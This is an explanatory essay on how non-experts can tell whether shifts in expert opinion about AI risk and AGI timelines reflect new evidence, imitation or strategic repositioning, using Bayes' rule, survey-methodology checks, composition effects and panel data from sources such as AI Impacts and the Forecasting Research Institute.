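# When experts reverse their views on AI risk: telling new evidence from imitation and strategy

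## Three explanations for a change in expert opinion

Expert opinion on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has changed direction several times since 2022. Researchers and company leaders have changed what they say, sometimes within months, about how soon very capable systems will arrive, how those systems will affect employment, and whether they could cause human extinction. Most people outside the field cannot check the technical arguments, but they must still decide how much to change their own views when experts change theirs.

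A reversal here means a large change, within months or a few years, in the stated position of most members of an expert community or of its most visible members. The experts may have learned something new, followed one another, or begun to benefit from saying something different. Someone who never saw the evidence can learn about AI from the first kind of reversal, but may learn very little from the other two.

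In September 2026, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but also that ignoring people who had seen unreleased models seemed reckless. Both points are fair, but they don't give readers a way to judge the warnings.

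### The shifts since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who had recently changed their minds about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

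The next swings were in "timelines", or forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Timelines shortened in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Timelines then lengthened, with the expected date of strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moving from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who had published a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, also moved their dates back that winter. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours had added a postscript to its article because experts were shortening their timelines again.

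In May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had softened his own warnings about jobs earlier that month. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But in the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah repeated that AI might displace human labor on a very large scale, a contrast Axios drew in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

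In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual and manageable progress, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano's statement looks like a change of view, but Hubinger's may not be, since Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traced similar estimates from leading figures back over years.

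These shifts concern different claims. Altman sounded calmer about jobs in May and more alarmed about control in September, and someone can consistently hold both views. Likewise, a forecaster can push back their AGI forecast by three years and still think AGI will be just as dangerous.

### Updating, imitation and repositioning

Updating means changing a belief because new evidence or a new argument bears on it. Imitation, also called social contagion, means adopting a view because others hold it. Repositioning means changing what one says because the rewards for saying it have changed, whether or not the belief has. These rewards include money, standing among colleagues, access to officials, and no longer being penalized for speaking out.

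To an outside observer, one change of opinion can fit more than one of these explanations. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, "slop". Two months later, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Karpathy was calling them "alien tools". Better agents had appeared in between, which suggests he was updating on new evidence. But many other people were changing their minds in the same weeks, so he may have been imitating them. We can't tell from the two remarks alone which explanation is right, or whether rewards played any part.

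It helps to ask what else should be true under each explanation, because the definitions lead to different expectations on at least five points.

| | Updating | Imitation | Repositioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Soon after a result, event or argument that bears on the question | Soon after admired colleagues move, even if nothing new has come out | Around a change in rewards, such as a share sale, a new job or a turn in public mood |
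| **Who moves first** | People who saw the evidence earliest or understand it best | Prominent people, then those who watch them | People with the most to gain or lose; those with no stake stay put |
| **Stated reasons** | Specific and open to checking, with differences from person to person | General, or the same few phrases, or simply the names of other experts | Suited to the audience, and often resting on facts that were old when the change came |
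| **Private views** | Change along with public ones | Change along with public ones | Stay the same, or changed at some other time |
| **When the evidence turns** | The view turns too, roughly in proportion | The view holds until colleagues move, then may collapse quickly | The view holds for as long as it pays |

None of these is decisive, and some are weaker than they look. Timing is a poor guide in AI because potential evidence arrives almost constantly. 80,000 Hours describes one day in early February 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models, and Anthropic released another twelve days later. An expert who changed position that month for any reason would have done so within weeks of an impressive release.

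Stated reasons have a different weakness, because experts give them whether they are responding to new evidence, imitating others or acting strategically. An imitator can usually find an argument for a view after adopting it, and an expert who changes position for strategic reasons has a strong motive to do the same. An outsider therefore learns little from the fact that an expert gives a reason. It is more useful to know whether the reason was new when the expert's view changed, and whether it is precise enough that it could have turned out false.

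Private views distinguish repositioning from updating and imitation, because people who update or imitate believe what they say. Outsiders seldom see those private views, but some testimony suggests that repositioning can bring public statements closer to them, so it isn't necessarily lying. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press while they "express fear privately". If that is right, a later and blunter warning from one of them would be repositioning *towards* an existing belief. The Center for AI Safety said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its 2023 statement, a short text with many names, would make it easier. Some signatories may have changed only their willingness to sign.

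The last row of the table is probably the most informative, but it takes patience to apply. The *AI 2027* forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025 and shortened them a few months later, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they named the measurements that had changed their minds. People who respond to new evidence behave this way, but so might people in a crowd whose mood swings back and forth. 80,000 Hours suspected that some of that winter's swing was "hype feeding on itself".

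### Weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule

Since no single clue decides the matter, an outsider needs a way to combine clues of different strength. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. For an explanation H and an observation E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the weight one gives the explanation before the observation. P(E | H) is the probability of the observation if the explanation is true. P(H | E) is the weight one should give the explanation afterwards. P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the explanations. Dividing by it makes the new weights sum to one.

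The following case and its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. An expert has reversed position, and an outsider initially assigns a 40 percent probability that the main cause was updating, 35 percent that it was imitation and 25 percent that it was repositioning. The outsider then learns that the reversal came days after two famous colleagues did the same, and that the expert cited no new result. Suppose both facts would hold in 20 percent of cases of updating, 60 percent of cases of imitation and 40 percent of cases of repositioning.

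| Main cause | Weight before | Probability of the observation | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 21% |
| Imitation | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.210 | 54% |
| Repositioning | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 26% |

The products add up to 0.39, and dividing each by that total gives the last column (which sums to 101 because of rounding). Imitation was the second most likely explanation, and its probability is now slightly above one half.

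An observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one than under the other. Here the ratio of imitation to updating is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, so the odds between them triple, from 35:40 to 105:40. Dividing all three probabilities by ten, to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, would give the same final weights because the ratios would not change. An observation that is equally probable under every explanation has a ratio of 1 and leaves the weights unchanged, however striking it is. For example, an expert sounding sincere is about equally probable under updating and imitation, so it does little to distinguish them.

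A ratio of 3 is moderate evidence, so the starting weights still matter. An outsider who began at 80 percent for updating and 10 percent for each of the others would end, after the same observation, at about 62, 23 and 15 percent, and should still think updating is the most likely cause. Two outsiders can therefore agree on how strong a clue is but reach different conclusions because their starting weights differ. They may disagree, for example, about how often experts in this field have followed fashion before.

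The column of probabilities is the hardest to fill in, and the numbers will be rough, because nobody has a large collection of expert reversals sorted by cause. Writing them down is still useful because it requires estimating how often suspicious timing occurs when a change of mind is sincere, which people tend to skip. For example, a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars is nearly always close to some share offering, deal, lawsuit or vote, so its chief executive's sincere changes of mind will often fall near one and look compromised.

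### Mixed causes, and why learning from others can be reasonable

The worked example asked for the main cause, but real reversals often have several, which can combine in one person. Few experts keep a record of how their views changed, and fewer publish the unflattering parts. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, reviewed past changes to a personal AGI forecast in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In mid-2024, Lifland's median, the date by which AGI was given a 50 percent chance of arriving, moved from 2038 to 2035. Lifland no longer remembered exactly why, but thought it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. By that December the median had moved to 2032, because of an early version of a forecasting model and higher scores than expected on a test of AI research skills.

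The three causes can also combine within a community. One researcher changes their view after seeing a new result, and colleagues who trust that researcher follow. The view is then common enough that a third group, who had believed it for years, can say so without risk to their careers. New evidence, imitation and strategy have each played a part, in that order, but the result looks like a single shift in opinion.

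The second group was not necessarily wrong to follow, because another person's opinion is evidence when that person may know something one does not. The AI Futures Project gives a version of this argument for counting the views of company researchers who expect AI to automate coding soon. If nobody at the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the views of those who do think so must count a little in its favor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, applied the same reasoning in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) when estimating how fast AI's boost to programmers' speed is growing. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested that the boost doubled about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to two colleagues who felt that the growth was slower.

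By the definition above, this is partly imitation, but it is also sensible. It matters to an outsider because, if Kokotajlo defers to two colleagues, their three estimates contain less information than three independent estimates would. An outsider who treats them as independent will be overconfident, even though each of the three people has behaved reasonably.

### The cause of a belief and its truth

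A claim made to help a share offering may still be true. Concluding that it is false because of the motive behind it is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Even if the coming share sales were the executives' only reason for the jobs retreat of May 2026, the Yale Budget Lab's findings, which Rogelberg also cites, would support the milder view just as strongly. The lab had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in the length of unemployment in jobs highly exposed to AI.

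Experts can also update their views honestly and still be wrong. People who lengthened their timelines in late 2025 had reasonable technical grounds, including the high cost of giving models ever more time to think. Within weeks, new models led many of them to reverse course.

The cause of a reversal does affect how much an outsider should learn *from the reversal*. The likelihood ratio here is the probability that experts would become alarmed if the danger is serious, divided by the probability that they would if it is not. When experts respond to good evidence, alarm is much more likely in the first case. Suppose the ratio is 4, again purely for illustration. An outsider who gave serious danger a 10 percent chance should then raise that to about 31 percent. If the experts would have become alarmed either way, because alarm had become fashionable or profitable, the ratio is close to 1 and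 the outsider should stay near 10 percent.

Critics quoted by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Proving this would remove one reason for thinking the danger large, but it would not provide a reason for thinking it small. An outsider who had never raised their estimate of the danger because of the warnings should therefore leave it unchanged. Pure imitation is also rarer than the simplest version of that explanation suggests, because somebody usually changed their mind first. If that person had good evidence, the crowd's reversal still reflects it, but that evidence should be counted only once, however many experts followed.

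How much a reversal should change an outsider's view also depends on how far they had already allowed for it. In an essay on changing one's mind about AI risk, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that experts signing letters and quitting their jobs can be a good reason to worry more, provided the evidence is unexpected. Someone who had said "I will worry when the experts do" should have asked at the time how likely that was, and started worrying a little in advance.

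## Establishing whether opinion changed, and whose

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to weigh explanations for a reversal only if a reversal took place. Journalists often infer a reversal from two surveys, or two sets of quotations, that differ in more than their dates. If different people answered, or the same people answered a different question, the average may have changed even though nobody changed their mind. So the first step is to find out whose opinion changed, on what, and by how much.

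### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. Its staff write to people who recently published at leading AI venues and ask when AI will reach various milestones and what the effects will be. The first round, in 2016, drew 352 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares that round with those of summer 2022 and October 2023. The 2023 sample was almost four times as large as the 2022 sample because the team wrote to researchers from six venues instead of two.

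| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| **Response rate** | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| **Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people** | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| **Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people** | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| **Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction** | 5% | 5% | 5% |
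| **Share who want society to give AI safety research higher priority** | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The expected date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent throughout. So the 2023 survey supports the claim that researchers changed their minds about timing, but not that they became more afraid.

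On some measures, researchers became less afraid. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Over the same period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The median stayed at 5 percent because people tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so many can lower their estimates without changing it.

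Chance is an unlikely explanation for that ten-point fall. The standard error of a difference between two shares, which measures how far it would typically stray through the luck of who answered, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people who answered. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023 it comes to about 2.3 points, and the fall was more than four times that. But the formula assumes that the two groups differ only by luck. In 2022, 27 percent of respondents gave up before the end of the survey, against 5 percent in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to persist in 2022, the earlier figure was too high and some of the decline isn't real.

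The shift in timing looks more reliable. Grace and colleagues tested it on one version of the question and found that chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. They also checked whether the four new venues had brought in people with different views. Respondents who had published at the two original venues, 58 percent of the 2023 sample, answered much like the rest. Still, the published comparison is between two groups of researchers and doesn't follow individuals from one round to the next.

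AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, an account of the methods that AI Impacts posted on October 31, 2025 (Grace, 2025). The journal article published that same month stops at 2023. The series therefore doesn't cover the lengthening of timelines in 2025 or the shortening that followed early in 2026, and anyone who cites the 2047 date as researchers' current view is citing answers from before reasoning models existed.

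### How wording can create a reversal

The two rows of dates in the table come from questions that look almost equivalent. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers were about seventy years apart in 2023, and more than sixty years apart in all three rounds.

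Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier on the question about tasks and 48 years earlier on the question about occupations. A reporter who mixed the two questions could quote the data accurately and still misstate the change. Comparing the 2022 answer about occupations with the 2023 answer about tasks would make the date seem to move 117 years earlier, while comparing the 2022 answer about tasks with the 2023 answer about occupations would make it seem to move 56 years later.

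Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. People asked about occupations had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. That may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

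Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave half its respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. AI Impacts used both methods in each round and combined them in the same way, so the effect should largely cancel out when rounds are compared. Even the later 2023 estimate was sooner than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, which is a good reason to believe that the shift in timing was real.

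A survey's headline date also depends on how the answers are combined. Each researcher supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. The reported date of 2047 is the year at which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the date that the typical researcher would name. A team that fitted or averaged the curves differently could report a different date from the same answers.

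The 2023 AI Impacts survey randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One asked about the outcome in general. Another asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which is narrower and so can't be more probable. But 51 percent of those asked about loss of control gave at least a 10 percent chance, against 47 percent of those asked the general question. That four-point difference is small enough to be luck, yet it was enough to make the median 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the general one. A reader who saw the general question reported one year and the loss-of-control question the next would conclude that experts' median estimate had doubled.

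The form of a question can affect non-experts' answers far more than this. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, it changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. Estimates were much lower when the researchers gave the odds of some rare events for comparison.

### Three percent, 58 percent or 77 percent

The best-known challenge to the AI Impacts results came from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers in an online archive. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the free-text replies. Malicious use came first, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 percent named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential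 threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the replies, called this result a "clear corrective" to media hype.

The UCL paper is weak evidence that researchers had calmed down since the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It appeared in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in June and July 2024, and the two surveys measure different things. The UCL question allowed only one answer, so it shows which worry respondents ranked first but little about how likely they thought the others were. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Another 4 percent of the UCL respondents named alignment and control, a worry closely related to extinction that the team counted separately.

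*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 experts whether they agreed with a list of statements, and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 percent had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. So the share of AI experts who "worry about catastrophe" is 3, 58 or 77 percent, depending on whether they are asked to name their greatest worry, estimate a probability or endorse a mild statement. Depending on the order in which these figures are presented, concern could appear to have fallen or risen sharply.

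O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also object to the AI Impacts approach in principle. They write that its framing treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, that demands for probabilities conceal uncertainty and diversity, and that the organization behind the survey has a focus on existential risk. Grace replies that the AI Impacts method is stronger than the UCL one in most respects that matter. AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders, does not mention risk in the invitation and compares respondents with people who did not reply. Grace puts the UCL response rate at 4 percent, against 15 percent for AI Impacts. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6 percent, counting everyone who began the survey, but the 4,260 responses it analyzed are 4 percent of the 99,516 people invited.

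Both sides are partly right, but they disagree mostly about whether the *level* of the answers means anything. A higher response rate does not make researchers good at forecasting, and Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough. An outsider can still detect *change* with an imperfect question if the question stays the same, because a constant bias cancels out in the comparison. AI Impacts has repeated its questions almost word for word since 2016. The UCL survey has been run only once, so it can't show a trend until someone repeats it.

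The same caution applies to a newer headline. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The nearest AI Impacts figure is from 2023, when 35 percent preferred slower progress. The apparent rise of at least fifteen points may well be real, but these two figures can't establish it because the survey questions differed. AI Impacts asked what rate of *global* progress over five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", and did not offer a complete stop as an option. A researcher could have preferred the current speed in 2023 and, without changing their mind, support slowing a few companies at the frontier.

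### How sampling can create a reversal

Even with identical wording, two surveys can't establish whether opinion changed if their respondents differ. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organizers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the typical answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, while AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent. The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, though its question also differed slightly and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

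Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, are easier to mistake for the AI research community than a Harvard audience is. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the range was 5 to 95 percent. Their median date for AGI was 2033.

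These numbers are useful evidence of what safety leaders believe, but showing that they changed their minds would require an earlier survey of the same kind of people. Comparing the numbers with the 5 percent and 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would suggest that experts' fears grew fivefold and their timelines shortened by fourteen years, but the difference may reflect who was asked. Most people who take up safety work do so because they already think the danger is large, as the organizers acknowledged when they published the results. A critic added that the invitations favored one school of thought within the field and that attendees had been reading memos by its leading members.

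*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the opposite bias, that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond to the AI Impacts survey, but only 10 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5 percent median, so enthusiasts can't be the source of that figure.

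A change in who responds is harder to rule out, and it can look exactly like a change of opinion. Suppose that 40 percent of a hypothetical 10,000 researchers are concerned about AI, and that none of them ever changes their mind. In the first round, 15 percent of the concerned and 15 percent of the unconcerned reply, so the survey correctly shows 40 percent concern. In the second round, after a year of alarming headlines, 20 percent of the concerned reply (800 people) but only 12 percent of the unconcerned (720 people). The survey now shows 53 percent concern, yet the overall response rate is still about 15 percent, so checking that rate would not reveal the problem. Any survey that most people don't answer can have this problem.

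### Composition effects

A group's average opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, even when every member responds, because the group's membership changes. This is a composition effect. For example, the share of an expert community concerned about AI could rise from 40 to 60 percent in a few years because half the members left and an equal number of more concerned newcomers replaced them.

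| | Share of the group | Concerned before | Concerned after | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members who stayed** | 50% | 42% | 48% | 3 points |
| **Members who left, and the newcomers who replaced them** | 50% | 38% (those who left) | 72% (newcomers) | 17 points |
| **Whole group** | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

If s is the share who stayed, the total change is

s × (stayers after − stayers before) + (1 − s) × (newcomers − leavers).

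Here that is 0.5 × (48 − 42) + 0.5 × (72 − 38), or 3 + 17. Conversion, meaning people changing their minds, explains 3 of the 20 points. Changes in staff explain the other 17, so a headline announcing that experts had reversed themselves would be misleading.

An outsider who wants to know how people already in the field reacted to new evidence should look at the 6-point rise among stayers, which adds only 3 points to the total because stayers are half the group. The 6 points are a net figure, so they could mean that 6 percent of stayers became concerned and none stopped being concerned, or that 20 percent became concerned and 14 percent stopped. In a group of 100, with 50 stayers, the net change would be three people.

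Composition effects can occur without anyone leaving the group. If 100 experts at 40 percent concern keep their views and 100 newcomers join at 72 percent, concern in the whole group rises to 56 percent. The same thing happens among the experts the public hears from when journalists start calling different people.

Field's survey gives a sense of how large the effect could be in AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement, in a sample with 9 percent safety researchers. If safety researchers had made up 30 percent, with the other groups shrinking in proportion, the average would have been about 2.8, slightly on the side of disagreement. That sample could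 easily have arisen, because Field found most of the safety researchers through a single Cambridge fellowship and chose how many to invite. (The safety group had at most about ten people, so its average is itself uncertain.)

Nationality and training can matter as much as specialty. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines that can do every task to arrive significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America did. They also gave higher probabilities of extinction, and in 2023 they were less likely than others to respond. If their share of conference authors grows, average timelines will shorten and the average probability given to extinction will rise, even if no one changes their mind.

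A composition effect can still be meaningful. The newcomers in the worked example may have joined because new evidence alarmed them, in which case they changed their minds before anyone counted them as experts. Or the leavers may have been unconcerned people whom a booming industry hired away. The decomposition shows whose histories to look into. A composition effect can take decades to appear when young scientists replace old ones, but in AI a hiring spree could produce one in a year.

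### Following the same people

The cleanest way to remove composition effects is a panel, a survey that asks the same people the same questions again. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel is due to run for three years. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests).

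In the first wave of its survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists spread probabilities over the ten levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results for people who answered both times.

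| | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| **Superforecasters** | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| **General public** | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

There were 264 experts and superforecasters. Of the participants, 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 percent rose and 11 percent fell by more than one level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent.

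So these experts did raise their expectations, but most not by much, and about three moved sharply down for every four who moved sharply up. If the percentages apply to all 264, roughly 40 people rose by more than a level and 29 fell by that much. If each of those 69 had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five, so the large movers alone don't establish a trend. The averages are better evidence because they use everyone's answers, and they rose in all three groups.

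The survey shows much less change than the public statements of the same nine months would suggest. There are several possible reasons. Opinion may have moved towards longer timelines in late 2025 and back by spring, in which case two survey waves nine months apart would show only the net change. The experts who make news may also change their views more often than the others. And the question was about the size of AI's impact, and people can raise their estimate of that without becoming more worried. In the spring wave, 57.5 percent of experts still expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next twenty years.

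A panel has its own problems. People who answer monthly questions about AI may start to follow the subject more closely than their colleagues do, and people who lose interest drop out, so the matched figures describe only those who remained. New questions also have no earlier answers from the same panel, and it's easy to compare them with another survey's answers instead. In the spring wave, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, three years later than the AI Impacts figure from 2023. The questions differed, so this was not a three-year lengthening of timelines. The institute had asked when a majority of panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, counted only non-physical work, and asked for a date on the assumption that it would happen before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80 percent chance of being true.

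Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey wave from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 percent if it is slow. Neither figure can be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5 percent, because both are conditional on how fast AI advances, and a catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is well short of extinction.

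#### Forecasts of a vote

Critics raised a more basic objection to another early LEAP question. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each one as the best match for what had happened. It reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as forecasting that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 55 percent chance of winning.

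A panelist might be 60 percent sure that progress will be so rapid that nine in ten colleagues will say so, and otherwise expect only one in twenty to say so. This panelist's probability of rapid progress is 60 percent, the most likely vote share is 90 percent, and the average vote share over both possibilities is 56 percent (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5). The panelist might give any of the three as an answer. The blogger titotal helped convince the Forecasting Research Institute that it had made an error, and by early December 2025 the institute had revised its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

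The institute asks for forecasts of the panel's vote because nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid", whereas the vote gives it an outcome it can use to score forecasters and reward accuracy. But this makes it harder to tell whether experts have changed their own views. A panelist who hears that colleagues have grown more excited should raise their forecast of the vote, even if their own opinion of AI hasn't changed. The forecasts therefore measure partly what experts believe and partly what they believe about one another. The question about the size of AI's impact, which produced the matched comparison, did not depend on a vote.

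#### Lasting changes and passing ones

Before LEAP, Baobao Zhang and colleagues had also followed AI researchers over time. Their 2019 survey included both new respondents and people who had answered the AI Impacts survey of 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress*, their 2022 paper, reports that the returning group's date for an even chance of machines that can do every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. This shift could not be distinguished from chance, probably because so few people had returned. Researchers contacted for the first time held views much like those of the 2016 respondents, so comparing those two groups showed hardly any change.

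This comparison predates ChatGPT and can't be used to judge opinion since then. It does illustrate a trade-off, because following the same people removes composition effects but often leaves a sample too small to detect anything but a large change. The 2019 survey can also mislead anyone assembling a trend. Grace and colleagues report that its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. Placed between the AI Impacts rounds, that figure would suggest that fear more than halved by 2019 and then recovered, even though a different team had polled a different sample.

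Surveying the same people twice still can't show whether a change will last. People give slightly different answers on different days, and a recent news story can shift their answers for a week. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey distinguished lasting changes from temporary ones using a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. Suppose someone answers 7 on a ten-point scale in the first interview and 9 in the second. If they have changed their mind, the third answer should be near 9. If they have a settled opinion and their answers vary around it, the best guess for the third is about 8, because the first answer is as informative as the second.

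Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior. On most of them, the answers fit settled opinions better than lasting change. Where people did change for good, they were somewhat more likely to be young, and the subject was more likely to be a prominent public issue. The respondents were ordinary Americans, whereas AI experts receive far more relevant information about AI than most people do about any subject. AI is also a very prominent issue. Lasting change is therefore more plausible among AI experts than these results suggest, but the 26 percent of LEAP participants who moved by more than a level probably include many whose next answer will drift back. Asking the same question in a third wave would show how many.

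### A checklist for claimed reversals

Four checks cover most of the ways an apparent change of opinion can be something else. A claim that fails one may still be true, but the figures offered for it do not show that it is.

1. **Is it the same question?** Compare the full wording, the definitions, the form of the answer and any questions that came just before. For a combined forecast, check that the analysts processed the answers in the same way. Use the dates when people answered, not the date of publication, which may be two years later.
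2. **Is it the same population?** "AI experts" can mean conference authors, company staff, safety specialists or whoever attended an event. Look for how the organizers found people, what the invitation told them and how many replied, and whether any of this changed between rounds.
3. **Are they the same people?** If so, ask how many moved in each direction and who dropped out. If not, look for the views of long-standing members separately from those of newcomers. Without either, treat the change as an upper limit on nothing: conversions could be fewer than the headline implies, or could be larger and hidden by new arrivals with opposite views.
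4. **Is the change larger than sampling error?** For two separate samples, a difference of less than about twice the standard error could easily be luck. With 100 people in each round and opinion near an even split, that means about 14 percentage points; with 1,000 in each, about 4.5. These margins allow for the luck of the draw and for nothing else, so a survey of thousands can still mislead if the wrong people answered.

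## Matching the change to new evidence

If the same experts have changed their answers to the same question, the next step is to look for something new that could explain the change. AI breakthroughs are so frequent that finding a recent one isn't enough.

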